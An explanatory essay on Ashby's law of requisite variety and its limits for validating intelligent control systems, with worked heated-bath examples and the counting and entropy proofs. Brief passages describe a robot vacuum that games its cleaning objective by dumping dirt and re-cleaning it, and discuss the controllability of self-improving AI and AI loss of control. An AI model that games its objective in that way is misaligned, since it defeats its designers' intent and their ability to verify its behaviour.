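# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the validation of intelligent control systems

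## Control, disturbance and validation: the basic ideas

A control system keeps something within limits despite outside disturbances. A thermostat holds a temperature, an autopilot holds an aircraft level, and an automated car stays in its lane. Such a system has to be tested before anyone relies on it. A controller with only a few behaviours is easy to test completely but may be unable to handle much of what happens outside the laboratory, while one with enough behaviours to handle those conditions may have too many for anyone to test.

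Writers on the validation of intelligent control systems often cite the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Roughly, a controller can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. Several words in that sentence have exact meanings, and the arguments about testing depend on them.

### Ashby and regulation

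Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who spent most of his working life in hospitals. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive lists the law first among the work he is known for, ahead of the homeostat, a machine he built that settled back into equilibrium after a disturbance. In his earlier book, *Design for a Brain* (1952), he looked for a mechanical explanation of how a nervous system adapts. He was directing research at Barnwood House in Gloucester when he wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, mainly for biologists with no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. His clinical purpose was to find the principles to follow in restoring normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity".

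This is why the book treats regulation first of all as a matter of survival. A mouse chased by a cat can change in many ways and stay alive. It can crouch, turn its head or lose an ear, but it dies if it is torn into four pieces. Ashby uses the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. A regulator is anything that stands between these variables and outside dangers and reduces the dangers' effect. A tortoise's shell does this passively, while a fencer without armour does it by watching his opponent and parrying. If the fencer is good enough, his blood volume after the duel is about what it would have been had he not fought.

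The same description fits machines. For an automatic pilot, the essential variables are yaw, pitch and roll, and Ashby's list of disturbances includes gusts of wind, passengers moving about the plane and irregular thrust from the engines. The last two come from inside the aircraft. A controller's "environment" is everything it has to take as given, not just the weather.

Ashby also describes a test for choosing between two thermostatic water-baths. The buyer runs each bath for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record does not reveal when heat or cold arrived. This is a small validation exercise, and a steady record is evidence only of how the bath handles the disturbances that occurred that day. Larger validation exercises cannot fully escape this limitation either.

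Ashby asks that a thermostat hold the temperature within close limits and that those limits be the ones the user wants. A thermostat that kept a bath at exactly 30°C through every draught would meet the first requirement but be useless to someone who needed 36°C.

### A heated bath, with numbers

In Ashby's example the user wants the water between 36°C and 37°C. The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose the water starts at 36.5°C, and one of four disturbances occurs in any ten-minute interval: nothing, a cold draught that lowers the temperature by 2°C, a cold object that lowers it by 4°C, or a jug of cold water that lowers it by 6°C. Strictly, a disturbance is anything in the environment that would change the outcome if the controller did nothing, so "nothing" is not a disturbance, but counting it as one keeps the arithmetic simple.

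The controller, which Ashby calls the regulator, chooses responses to keep outcomes acceptable. In this example, the responses are the heater settings off, low, medium and high, which add 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees respectively over the same ten minutes. The outcome is the temperature at the end of the interval, which depends on both the disturbance and the response. It is acceptable if it is between 36°C and 37°C.

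| Disturbance | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.5 | 38.5 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
| Draught | 34.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Cold object | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| Jug of cold water | 30.5 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 |

Each row has one acceptable entry. A controller that detects the disturbance in time and picks the matching setting ends every interval at 36.5°C.

Variety is either the number of distinguishable items in a set or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. Ashby uses both senses and relies on context to show which he means. The bath meets four disturbances, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and its controller has four responses, also 2 bits. If the heater jams in one position, the outcomes are the four entries in a single column, which is still 2 bits, so all the variety of the disturbances reaches the water. If the controller matches every disturbance,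 there is one outcome, and the variety of the outcomes is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This is what Ashby means when he says a good regulator blocks the flow of variety.

Bits are convenient because the varieties of independent factors add when measured in bits, while the numbers of cases multiply. If the room can also be at any of eight temperatures, regardless of what is happening to the water, the controller faces 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Bits can also make a large variety look small. Each extra bit doubles the number of cases, so 20 bits represents 1,048,576 of them.

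The variety of a set also depends on the observer. Ashby gives the example of a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close up can distinguish 64 signals, but one too far away to see which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Likewise, a tester who writes "something cold went in" for both the object and the jug lists three disturbances, about 1.6 bits, although four can still affect the water. Any figure for the variety of an environment therefore depends on how finely someone chose to describe it, and so does any claim to have tested a given share of the possible situations.

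### Verification, validation and two ways to fail

An engineer who has to approve the bath for use faces two separate questions. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gives their usual short forms. The question of verification is "Did I build the system right?", meaning whether the system meets its stated requirements. The question of validation, which the survey calls "validity", is "Did I build the right system?", meaning whether a system that meets its requirements does what people want in the environment where they use it. Tests can serve either purpose. The institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) has an entry for implementation testing under verification and one for testing and quality assurance under validation.

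Verification can reach a very high standard. One of the survey's examples is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

The survey sets out a general form for proofs about a controller that acts in the world: if the environment satisfies an assumption, the behaviour satisfies a requirement. For the bath, the theorem might be that if the water starts at 36.5°C and one of the four listed disturbances occurs during the interval, the temperature at the end of the interval lies between 36°C and 37°C. Provided that the sensor and heater work as described, the table is sufficient proof. The bath can still fall short of what its users need in two ways.

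The assumption may be false. Suppose a laboratory assistant puts a hot flask in the water, which adds 2 degrees. Nobody listed hot objects, and the heater cannot cool, so the best available response is "off" and the water ends at 38.5°C. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to an interval with a hot flask in the water.

The requirement may also be wrong. The survey takes an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook is a standard introduction to AI. Designers ask a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, but it can also empty its dirt container. It scores highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. The robot fully meets its requirement, and nothing unexpected happens in the environment, but the designers should have asked for a clean floor.

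According to the survey, the two faults can also combine, so that a system may do harm by satisfying a requirement that would have been harmless if the assumption had held. Suppose the bath's requirement is about the sensor reading and assumes that the sensor is in the water. Someone knocks the sensor loose, and it hangs in the air above the water. The controller then satisfies the requirement by heating the water far past 37°C, until the sensor reads 36.5°C.

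More proof does not fix either fault. The survey argues that engineers cannot verify the specification in the same way, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against, and that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. A false assumption can be found only by comparing it with the world. The disputes over Ashby's law are mostly about the assumption: how many kinds of disturbance an environment holds, and whether anyone can list them.

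### Intelligent controllers and open environments

The bath controller follows a four-line rule. If it has no memory and always does the same thing in the same situation, four trials can cover every line. An intelligent control system is a controller that perceives, plans or learns, so nobody has fully written down its behaviour in advance.

Memory alone can make a controller much harder to test. If its response depends on the last ten disturbances, including the current one, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or just over a million. Running each sequence separately, at ten minutes per disturbance, would take about two hundred years. Simulation would be much faster, but the simulator would also need to be validated.

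According to the survey, traditional software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. That ignorance is a reason to build in learning, but learning makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, typically of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε". These mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, and even then a meaningful guarantee can require a prohibitive number of examples. The survey mentions the weaker goal of verifying that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, leaving the real environment out of the proof. This is reasonable, but it leaves validation to establish whether that knowledge is right.

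An environment is open if nobody can list its possible disturbances in advance. Openness is different from size. Chess has more positions than anyone could ever try, but it is not open, because its rules determine every position. A public road is open, and so is a laboratory bench where people may put anything in the water, though the bench is a much smaller world than chess.

Engineers deal with openness partly by stating where a system is meant to work. For an automated vehicle, this statement is the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to operate, for instance divided highways by day, without snow, at up to 100 km/h. It is a large part of the assumption in the scheme above, in a form that people can check before they switch the system on. It does not close the environment by itself, because a mattress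 can still fall off a lorry on a dry motorway at noon.

They can also add a supervisor, which is a simpler device, or a person, that monitors the controller and can override it. The response the supervisor imposes is called the fallback. For the bath, a cut-out with its own sensor that disconnects the heater at 38°C is a supervisor, and "heater off" is its fallback. The cut-out would deal with the dislodged sensor but not the hot flask, since in that case the heater is already off.

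Whatever the design, testers need a measure of how much they have tested. An operational profile records how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. For the bath, the profile might show that, out of 100 intervals, nothing happens in 80, a draught comes in 15, a cold object in 4 and the jug in 1. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. A tester who has tried everything except the jug has covered three of the four disturbances, or 75 per cent. Weighted by the profile, the same tests cover 99 per cent of the intervals. The hot flask was not on the list of disturbances, so leaving it untested lowers neither figure.

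### Four positions on the law and validation

Some argue that the law makes full validation impossible, because a controller with enough variety for an open environment has more than any test programme can cover. Sceptics reply that the law proves much less, since it concerns the responses a controller must have, not how many tests would show that it uses them well. A more practical proposal is to narrow the task until the controller has enough variety for it, and to add a simple supervisor over the controller. Others propose that the controller learn the responses it lacks, while its makers keep gathering evidence about it after release.

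## What Ashby's law states and how it is proved

The controller of the heated bath could hold the water at 36.5°C because it had a different heater setting for each of the four disturbances. Ashby's law generalizes this example. For a given number of disturbances and responses, it sets a lower limit on how many different outcomes can occur, even with the best controller. The basic proof requires only counting.

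### The table

Ashby puts regulation aside at first and describes a game. Two players, D and R, have a table in front of them. D chooses a row, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where row and column meet is the outcome. R wins if it is an *a*. His first table is this one:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every round by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*. Someone outside the game has to decide which letter R should aim for, just as the user of the bath has to choose a water temperature between 36°C and 37°C.

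Ashby represents a control problem as a table in which the rows are disturbances, the columns are responses and the cells are outcomes. The table is everything the controller must take as given, which Ashby calls "the hard external world", though it also includes internal matters the controller cannot change. Holding an outcome constant can require a lot of movement. A searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles to keep the angle between the beam and the aircraft at zero. A driver on a winding lane keeps turning the wheel to stay the same distance from the verge.

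Other tables are less favourable to R. Ashby prints one with five rows and four columns in which R can always force *a* but can never get *c*, because no cell contains *c*. Little can be proved about R's chances if the cells may contain anything, so Ashby considers only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In these tables, if D changes rows and R stays in the same column, the outcome always changes. The bath satisfies this condition, since a heater stuck on any one setting gives four different temperatures for the four disturbances.

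### The counting proof

Suppose a table has a row for each of d disturbances and a column for each of r responses. The controller follows a rule that assigns one response to each disturbance, and it may assign the same response to several disturbances.

At least one column serves d/r rows or more, because otherwise the r columns together would serve fewer than d rows and some disturbance would have no response. The outcomes in those rows all differ, because no outcome repeats within a column. Any rule therefore produces at least d/r different outcomes.

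Ashby reaches the same result by going down the table one row at a time. To keep getting the same outcome, R has to use a new column in each row. After r rows, R has used every column, so the next row must add a new outcome to the set.

A larger bath gives an example with 12 disturbances and 4 responses. In each interval, something cools the water by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 11, and the heater can add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. The cells show the net change in temperature.

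| Cooling | Add 0 | Add 3 | Add 6 | Add 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| 1 | **−1** | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| 2 | **−2** | +1 | +4 | +7 |
| 3 | −3 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 4 | −4 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| 5 | −5 | **−2** | +1 | +4 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 7 | −7 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 8 | −8 | −5 | **−2** | +1 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| 10 | −10 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |
| 11 | −11 | −8 | −5 | **−2** |

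Whatever rule the controller follows, it must use the same heater setting for at least three of the twelve disturbances. Those three leave the water at three different temperatures, so no rule can produce fewer than three outcomes. The rule in bold produces exactly three, leaving the water unchanged, one degree colder or two degrees colder.

In bits, the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 12 = 3.58 and the responses log₂ 4 = 2. Division becomes subtraction, and the outcomes have a variety of at least 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits, which is log₂ 3. If V_D, V_R and V_O stand for the varieties of disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, the law is

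V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Ashby summarized the law as "variety can destroy variety". When d/r is not a whole number, the minimum number of outcomes is d/r rounded up. Thirteen disturbances and four responses would give at least four outcomes, since 13/4 is 3.25.

The figure is a minimum, and in some tables no rule can reach it. If all 48 cells of a 12-by-4 table were different, every rule would produce 12 outcomes, and having four responses would not help the controller. The table Ashby uses for his proof has nine rows and three columns, so the law gives a minimum of three outcomes, but its letters are arranged so that the best possible rule produces five. Enough variety in the responses is necessary for good control, but whether it is also sufficient depends on the table.

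Control succeeds when every outcome that occurs is acceptable. If the user would accept *a* different outcomes, a controller facing *d* disturbances needs at least *d*/*a* responses. The user of the larger bath who starts at 36.5°C and wants to stay between 36°C and 37°C will accept only one result, "no change", so the heater would need twelve settings. With four, it can succeed on at most four of the twelve disturbances. If the user accepts anything from 34°C to 37°C, all three outcomes in bold are acceptable and four settings are enough. A looser requirement therefore reduces the variety that a controller needs, and so does a constraint on the environment that removes rows from the table.

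### What the system absorbs without help

Many real systems break the condition that no outcome repeats within a column, because different disturbances often have the same effect. For example, someone may put one of four cold flasks at the left end, in the middle or at the right end of a heated bath, which makes twelve possible disturbances. If the water is still, the thermometer reading depends on both the flask and its place, and each heater setting may give twelve different readings. If a stirrer mixes the water, the place no longer matters, and each reading appears three times in every column.

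Let k be the largest number of times that any outcome appears in one column. The counting proof needs only a small change. Some column still serves at least d/r rows, but each outcome can now fill up to k of them, so the number of different outcomes is at least d/(r × k). In bits,

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R.

Ashby's book prints "log V_R" at this point, although V_R is already a logarithm. For the stirred bath, 12/(4 × 3) = 1, or 3.58 − 1.58 − 2 = 0 bits. The outcomes can now be reduced to one, and a heater with one setting for each flask does this without information about where the flask went in.

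So k measures what the system absorbs before the controller acts. It is very large for the tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blow to the same slight effect. In Ashby's five-by-four table, one column contains an *a* in each of its first four rows. If D never plays the fifth row, R can win every time by choosing that column, without knowing which row D has played.

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this effect buffering in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory. They warn that people often quote the law as requiring a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, and that this stronger form "does not hold in general" because it leaves out buffering. The warning is correct, since the stirred bath needs only four responses for twelve disturbances. Their own example is a bacterium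 that copes with many kinds of food and poison using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. This example is less clear than the stirrer because a bacterium acts many times in succession. Ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences, so some of its success may come from variety that a count of two does not capture.

The value of k depends on how the disturbances are described. An engineer who did not record where the flask goes in would list four disturbances, find k = 1, and still conclude that the heater needs four settings. The two descriptions lead to the same conclusion here because the flask's position does not affect the thermometer. People disagree about how to count disturbances when nobody knows which differences matter.

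### The entropy form

Counting gives the same weight to a disturbance that happens every minute and one that happens once a year. Ashby also proves a version of the law that takes frequencies into account, using entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the possible values of a variable X have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H(X) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them, in bits. For n equally likely values it is log₂ n, the same as the variety, and it is lower when some values are more likely than others.

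Write D, R and O for the disturbance, the response and the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains, on average, for someone who knows the disturbance. It is zero if the controller always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. The condition about columns now becomes an inequality:

H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R).

This means that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance was. It holds when no outcome repeats within a column, because the column and the outcome then determine the row. The proof has three steps.

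1. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. Replacing H(D|R) with H(O|R), which is at least as large, gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R).
3. Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(O|R) ≤ H(O). Putting H(O) into the line above and rearranging gives the result:

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

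If the system absorbs some of the disturbances, a further term K comes off the right-hand side, as log₂ k did before.

The last two terms have a simple meaning. H(R) is the uncertainty about the response beforehand, and H(R|D) is what is left of it for someone who has learned the disturbance. The difference, H(R) − H(R|D), is what information theorists call the mutual information between the two, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out. It is the amount of information that the responses carry about the disturbances. The law therefore also reads

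H(O) ≥ H(D) − (information that the responses carry about the disturbances).

If all twelve amounts of cooling in the larger bath are equally likely, H(D) is 3.58 bits. A controller that follows the rule in bold uses each of its four settings a quarter of the time and always responds the same way to a given disturbance. Its responses therefore carry 2 bits of information about the disturbances, and the entropy of the outcomes is 1.58 bits, the least the law allows.

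If the same heater has a poor sensor that registers only whether the cooling was less than 6 degrees, the controller can do no better than to add nothing when it was and 6 degrees when it wasn't. Its responses then carry 1 bit, and six outcomes (2.58 bits) remain. Two of the heater's four settings are of no use without a better sensor.

Finally, suppose the controller chooses a setting at random. H(R) is still 2 bits, but so is H(R|D), because the responses carry no information about the disturbances. The law therefore gives a minimum outcome entropy of 3.58 bits, the same as for a jammed heater. The actual entropy is higher, at 4.24 bits, because random heating adds variation of its own. The water can end anywhere from 11 degrees too cold to 9 degrees too warm.

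Because entropy is an average, it can be a misleading measure of safety. In the original bath's operational profile, the jug of cold water comes in only 1 interval out of 100, and the disturbances have an entropy of 0.92 bits, compared with 2 bits when each kind counts equally. If the heater has no high setting, the controller's best response to the jug is medium, which leaves the water at 34.5°C. The outcomes then have an entropy of only 0.08 bits, although the water is well outside its limits in 1 interval out of 100. If the controlled system were a vehicle, an accident might happen in that interval. Entropy also does not measure whether a steady outcome is the one the user wants. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999) accordingly treats the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

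### The controller as a communication channel

Shannon had already proved a closely related result about messages. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise reverses one in a hundred of them at random. An observer who sees both the input and the output sends corrections down an extra line. There are only about ten errors a second, but the corrections have to show where the errors are, which takes at least 81 bits a second. Shannon's theorem 10 states that an extra line of lower capacity cannot remove all the errors.

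Ashby matches the two problems part by part. Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance, and his correction channel corresponds to the regulator, R. The message corresponds to the outcome that the regulator should hold constant, so it is a message with zero entropy. Ashby concludes in the book that R's capacity as a regulator "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication". *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*, his 1958 paper, which Springer reprinted in 1991, sets out the connection again.

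Ashby's law matches only part of Shannon's Theorem 10. The theorem also guarantees that, if the extra capacity is large enough, some way of encoding the messages will bring the share of errors as close to zero as one likes. Ashby describes this result in an earlier chapter. His own law gives no such guarantee, because a controller cannot choose its table as an engineer chooses a code, and some tables allow no good rule.

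Reading the law in terms of channel capacity allows rough calculations about real controllers, and Ashby sets several as exercises. In one, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, and faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. The dangers amount to at most 10 bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so it has ample capacity, though this does not show that the insect can tell a dangerous object from a harmless one.

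A general in another exercise is worse off. The opposing army has ten divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day in its manoeuvres, for a total of ten million. His ten signallers can pass him a total of 576,000 bits a day. Better signallers would not be enough, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Everything that enters or leaves a controller passes through a channel, and the narrowest channel limits how much it can control. Ashby illustrates restricted input with a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, and restricted output with a ship whose rudder is stuck.

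A controller that has to follow changing instructions needs capacity for the instructions as well as the disturbances. In another of Ashby's exercises, instructions arrive at 20 bits a second and disturbances at 5, but the system absorbs some of the disturbances, so only 2 bits a second would get through if the controller did nothing. The controller has to take in at least 2 bits a second about the disturbances and 20 about the instructions, and its responses have to carry at least 22 bits a second.

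Ashby applied the idea less carefully to politics. He wrote that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He did not count the disturbances or estimate what the country absorbed without orders. The figure also depends on whether the officials who carried out the orders belong to the regulator or to the thing regulated. Ashby conceded that the statement's truth would have to be tested in the future and thought that its chief virtue was its exactness, but it is not exact without a table.

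### Acting on the disturbance or on the error

In the game, R sees D's move before anything else happens. Some real controllers can also respond to a disturbance before it affects the outcome. A mouse that sees a cat coming can reach its hole before the cat strikes, and an automated car can brake when it detects a pedestrian, before any collision occurs.

A thermostat cannot respond to a disturbance before it affects the temperature. Ashby writes that it is unable to say "I see someone coming with a cold flask". It reacts only when the water begins to cool, and by then the outcome has already started to go wrong. Ashby calls this kind of controller error-controlled. A car's lane-keeping system works this way when it corrects drift caused by a side wind, and so does the body when it makes more red blood cells after a long shortage of oxygen.

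Ashby argued that an error-controlled regulator cannot be perfect because it gets information about disturbances only through the outcome. The more steadily it holds the outcome, the less information it gets. If it held the water at exactly 36.5°C through every disturbance, its thermometer reading would never change, and it would have no signal to respond to.

He also mentions a formal version without writing it out. Suppose that the response depends only on the outcome and that two different disturbances lead to the same outcome. The controller would then make the same response to both, so both would fall in the same column. But no outcome appears twice in a column, so different disturbances must lead to different outcomes, and the controller does not reduce variety at all.

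This is consistent with how well thermostats work, because variety counts outcomes without regard to how far apart they are. Suppose the heater in the original bath can run at any power and adds 19 degrees for every degree that the water is below 36.5°C. A draught that would have cooled the water by 2 degrees now leaves it only 0.1 degrees too cold, because a shortfall of 0.1 produces 1.9 degrees of heating. The cold object leaves it 0.2 degrees too cold, and the jug 0.3. Four disturbances still produce four outcomes, or 2 bits, but all of them lie between 36°C and 37°C. Ashby similarly explains that where outcomes lie on a continuous scale, a controller can let small errors occur and use the information in them to prevent large ones.

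The formal result also assumes that the response depends only on the present outcome. Many industrial controllers store a running total of past errors. Such a controller can bring the water back to exactly 36.5°C if the disturbance stays constant for long enough, but only after the water has cooled. When a single error is fatal, as when a car hits a pedestrian, this memory does not help prevent it, so the controller has to detect the danger in advance. Later theorems, such as the one cited in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), quantify how much a feedback controller gains from its measurements.

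Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, call Ashby's perfect regulator unrealisable, since it would have to counter a disturbance as it was happening. They compare it to the frictionless surface in a physics course. This is fair for the water bath but too strong in general. Ashby says that the sequence of the game occurs in many real cases, including that of the mouse. A controller needs advance warning, and Ashby points out that organisms and societies have developed ways of getting it, from the sense of smell to telegraph cables that carry news of a perishable cargo before the ship arrives.

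### Enough responses, wrongly used

A controller may have a response for every disturbance and plenty of warning, and still fail because it chooses the wrong responses. The two controllers below regulate the original bath with the same four heater settings, but one follows the correct rule and the other is wired in reverse.

| Disturbance | Correct rule | Result (°C) | Reversed rule | Result (°C) |
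|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Off | 36.5 | High | 42.5 |
| Draught | Low | 36.5 | Medium | 38.5 |
| Cold object | Medium | 36.5 | Low | 34.5 |
| Jug of cold water | High | 36.5 | Off | 30.5 |

The two controllers have the same variety, but the second never produces an acceptable temperature, and its results are spread over 12 degrees, compared with 6 for a jammed heater. Four disturbances and four responses allow 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, and only one of them always keeps this bath within its limits. For the 12-by-4 bath, with the looser limits of 34°C to 37°C, only one of the 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible rules does so. A list of a controller's responses is therefore very weak evidence that it works.

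A control system also needs what Heylighen and Joslyn call knowledge. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* (2001), it must "know" which action to select for a given disturbance. In the simplest case, this knowledge is a list of rules such as "if the temperature is too low, heat". Designers may build it into the wiring, and in living things it may lie in genes or in learned connections between neurons. Without it, the system has to try actions blindly, and the more actions it has, the less likely a blind choice is to be right. Adding responses therefore makes a controller more capable but also gives it more wrong actions to choose from.

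They measure a controller's ignorance by H(R|D), the term in the entropy form that is zero when the disturbance determines the response, so zero represents complete knowledge. They credit the extended inequality to the systems theorist Aulin. The reversed controller shows the weakness of this measure. It always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, so its H(R|D) is zero and its responses carry a full 2 bits of information about the disturbances, but those responses do harm. H(R|D) measures how consistently a controller responds, not whether its responses lead to good outcomes.

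Heylighen and Joslyn regard their principle as equivalent to a theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). In that paper, Conant and Ashby showed that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. People often cite the title alone, which omits the simplicity condition. The theorem does not cover a controller that works well but has a lot of unnecessary machinery, or one that works only fairly well. Most large learned controllers probably fall into one or both of these groups.

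### What the theorem assumes

The counting version of the law rests on the following assumptions.

- There is a finite list of disturbances, a finite list of responses, and a fixed table in which each pair produces one outcome.
- No outcome appears more than k times in any column, with k = 1 in the simplest version.
- The controller makes one response to each disturbance, and always the same one.
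- Every disturbance on the list occurs at some point. If some never do, the outcomes that actually appear may be fewer than the minimum.

The entropy version replaces the last two items with probabilities. Each disturbance has a fixed probability, and the controller may vary its response to the same disturbance. The condition on columns becomes H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R), or H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K if the system absorbs some of the disturbances.

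The proof holds whether or not the controller can observe the disturbance, because it allows for the best possible rule, and a controller that observes less can do no better. It also holds regardless of what the controller is made of or how it acquired its rule, so it covers thermostats, people and neural networks.

Each pair must produce one outcome, but in practice the same response to the same disturbance often gives different results. Ashby deals with this by counting whatever causes the variation as part of the disturbance. If the mains voltage fluctuates and changes what the heater does, the voltage becomes part of the disturbance. So does the system's starting state, if nobody can standardise it. When several things happen at once, as when a cyclist meets traffic and gusts of wind together, each combination counts as one disturbance. Ashby adds that nobody can deal with noise "magically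 by merely thinking differently about it". The list of disturbances grows, so that twelve amounts of cooling and five possible voltages make sixty disturbances, and the controller needs a more complicated rule to handle them.

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns how things can be arranged in a rectangular table. No new device or circuit could overturn it, any more than a new material could make it possible to arrange three objects in a square. However, the table for a particular controller in a particular environment depends on facts about the world that the proof does not establish, namely the list of disturbances, the outcome of each response and the value of k.

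## The case that the law puts full validation out of reach

To apply Ashby's law to a real controller, an engineer must first write out its table, which nobody can finish for an open environment. Some writers conclude that no amount of testing can fully validate an intelligent control system. Full validation here means establishing that the controller will keep outcomes acceptable in every situation it meets, which requires more than showing that it has done well so far.

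In its strongest form the argument has three premises.

1. In an open environment nobody can list the disturbances, so nobody can check that the controller has enough responses for them.
2. A controller that does have enough responses can behave in more ways than anyone can examine.
3. Whoever or whatever supervises the controller has to cope with the same variety, so the problem recurs one level up.

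The first two premises imply that any controller simple enough to test completely will sooner or later meet a disturbance it cannot handle, because a controller that could handle every disturbance would be too complex to test completely. The third premise rules out an obvious workaround, accepting an untested controller and putting something trustworthy in charge of it.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two extremes, a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe and a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The program is safe and fully controllable because engineers can verify its source code, but it is useful only for tic-tac-toe. He believes nobody could fully control the superintelligence.

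None of the three premises follows from the law alone. The law gives a minimum number of responses for a given number of disturbances. It does not establish that roads and laboratories are open environments, although they are, or that people cannot examine a very large number of behaviours, which is a claim about testing. The third premise depends most on the law, because a supervisor that corrects outcomes is itself a controller, to which the law applies.

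### Disturbances that nobody can list

The proof of the law assumes a finite list of disturbances, so strictly the law does not apply where no such list exists. It can still be applied to each partial list, however. Suppose engineers list twelve disturbances that each need a different response, and build a controller with twelve responses. If a thirteenth disturbance turns up that needs its own response, the controller will need thirteen. As long as new kinds of disturbance may keep turning up, no fixed number of responses is certain to be enough.

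A controller can handle some new disturbances with the responses it already has. The heated bath's controller could handle another cold flask of a familiar kind but not a hot one, and the engineers cannot tell in advance which will come next. They therefore cannot confirm that the controller has enough responses, although it may have enough.

Automated driving is a practical example. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) discusses how to argue from evidence that the remaining risk from automated vehicles is tolerable. One of the standards it examines, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from a system's weaknesses even when no component has broken, such as a camera's inability to see well in poor light. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation that exposes such a weakness. Engineers search for triggering conditions and deal with the ones they find by changing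 the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They then have to argue that the ones they have not found are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for this remainder. They also hold that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. Poor light is an obvious triggering condition, but specific combinations of conditions on the road and states of the vehicle are much harder to predict.

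More testing does not remove the difficulty, because engineers need a sufficiently complete model of the operational design domain before they can judge whether their test data are complete. Burton and McDermid say the ability to produce such a model is itself uncertain. They call ignorance that the system and the people assuring it are unaware of "ontological uncertainty", and they argue that only measures from outside the system can resolve it. If testers choose test situations from the designers' list, the tests will have the same gaps as the list.

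The requirements may have gaps too. Burton and McDermid describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The gap arises partly because the environment and the system itself are unpredictable, and it grows as decisions pass from a driver, who understands their context, to a machine that does not.

Burton and McDermid explain the problem using complexity science rather than Ashby's law. They define a complex system as one whose behaviour nobody would predict from knowing its parts and how they interact. Burton, McDermid and colleagues had already attributed the difficulty of arguing that an automated vehicle is safe to its complex, unpredictable and constantly changing environment in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (2021). The first premise therefore does not depend on the law, because an unlisted situation would be a problem for a validator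 even if there were no minimum number of responses.

Burton and McDermid treat complete knowledge of a system as an unachievable ideal from the start, but they do not conclude that regulators can never approve automated vehicles. They propose conditions for deploying vehicles without that knowledge. Their proposal leaves out systems that change their own goals, and it allows machine learning only for specific tasks.

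In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite the law and treat requisite variety as one of four requirements for control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Designers may not know in advance how much variety they need, particularly in social settings. Norms and beliefs there can drift without anyone noticing, so variety that is sufficient now may become insufficient. They conclude that in practice no system will ever have enough variety to counteract every possible disturbance.

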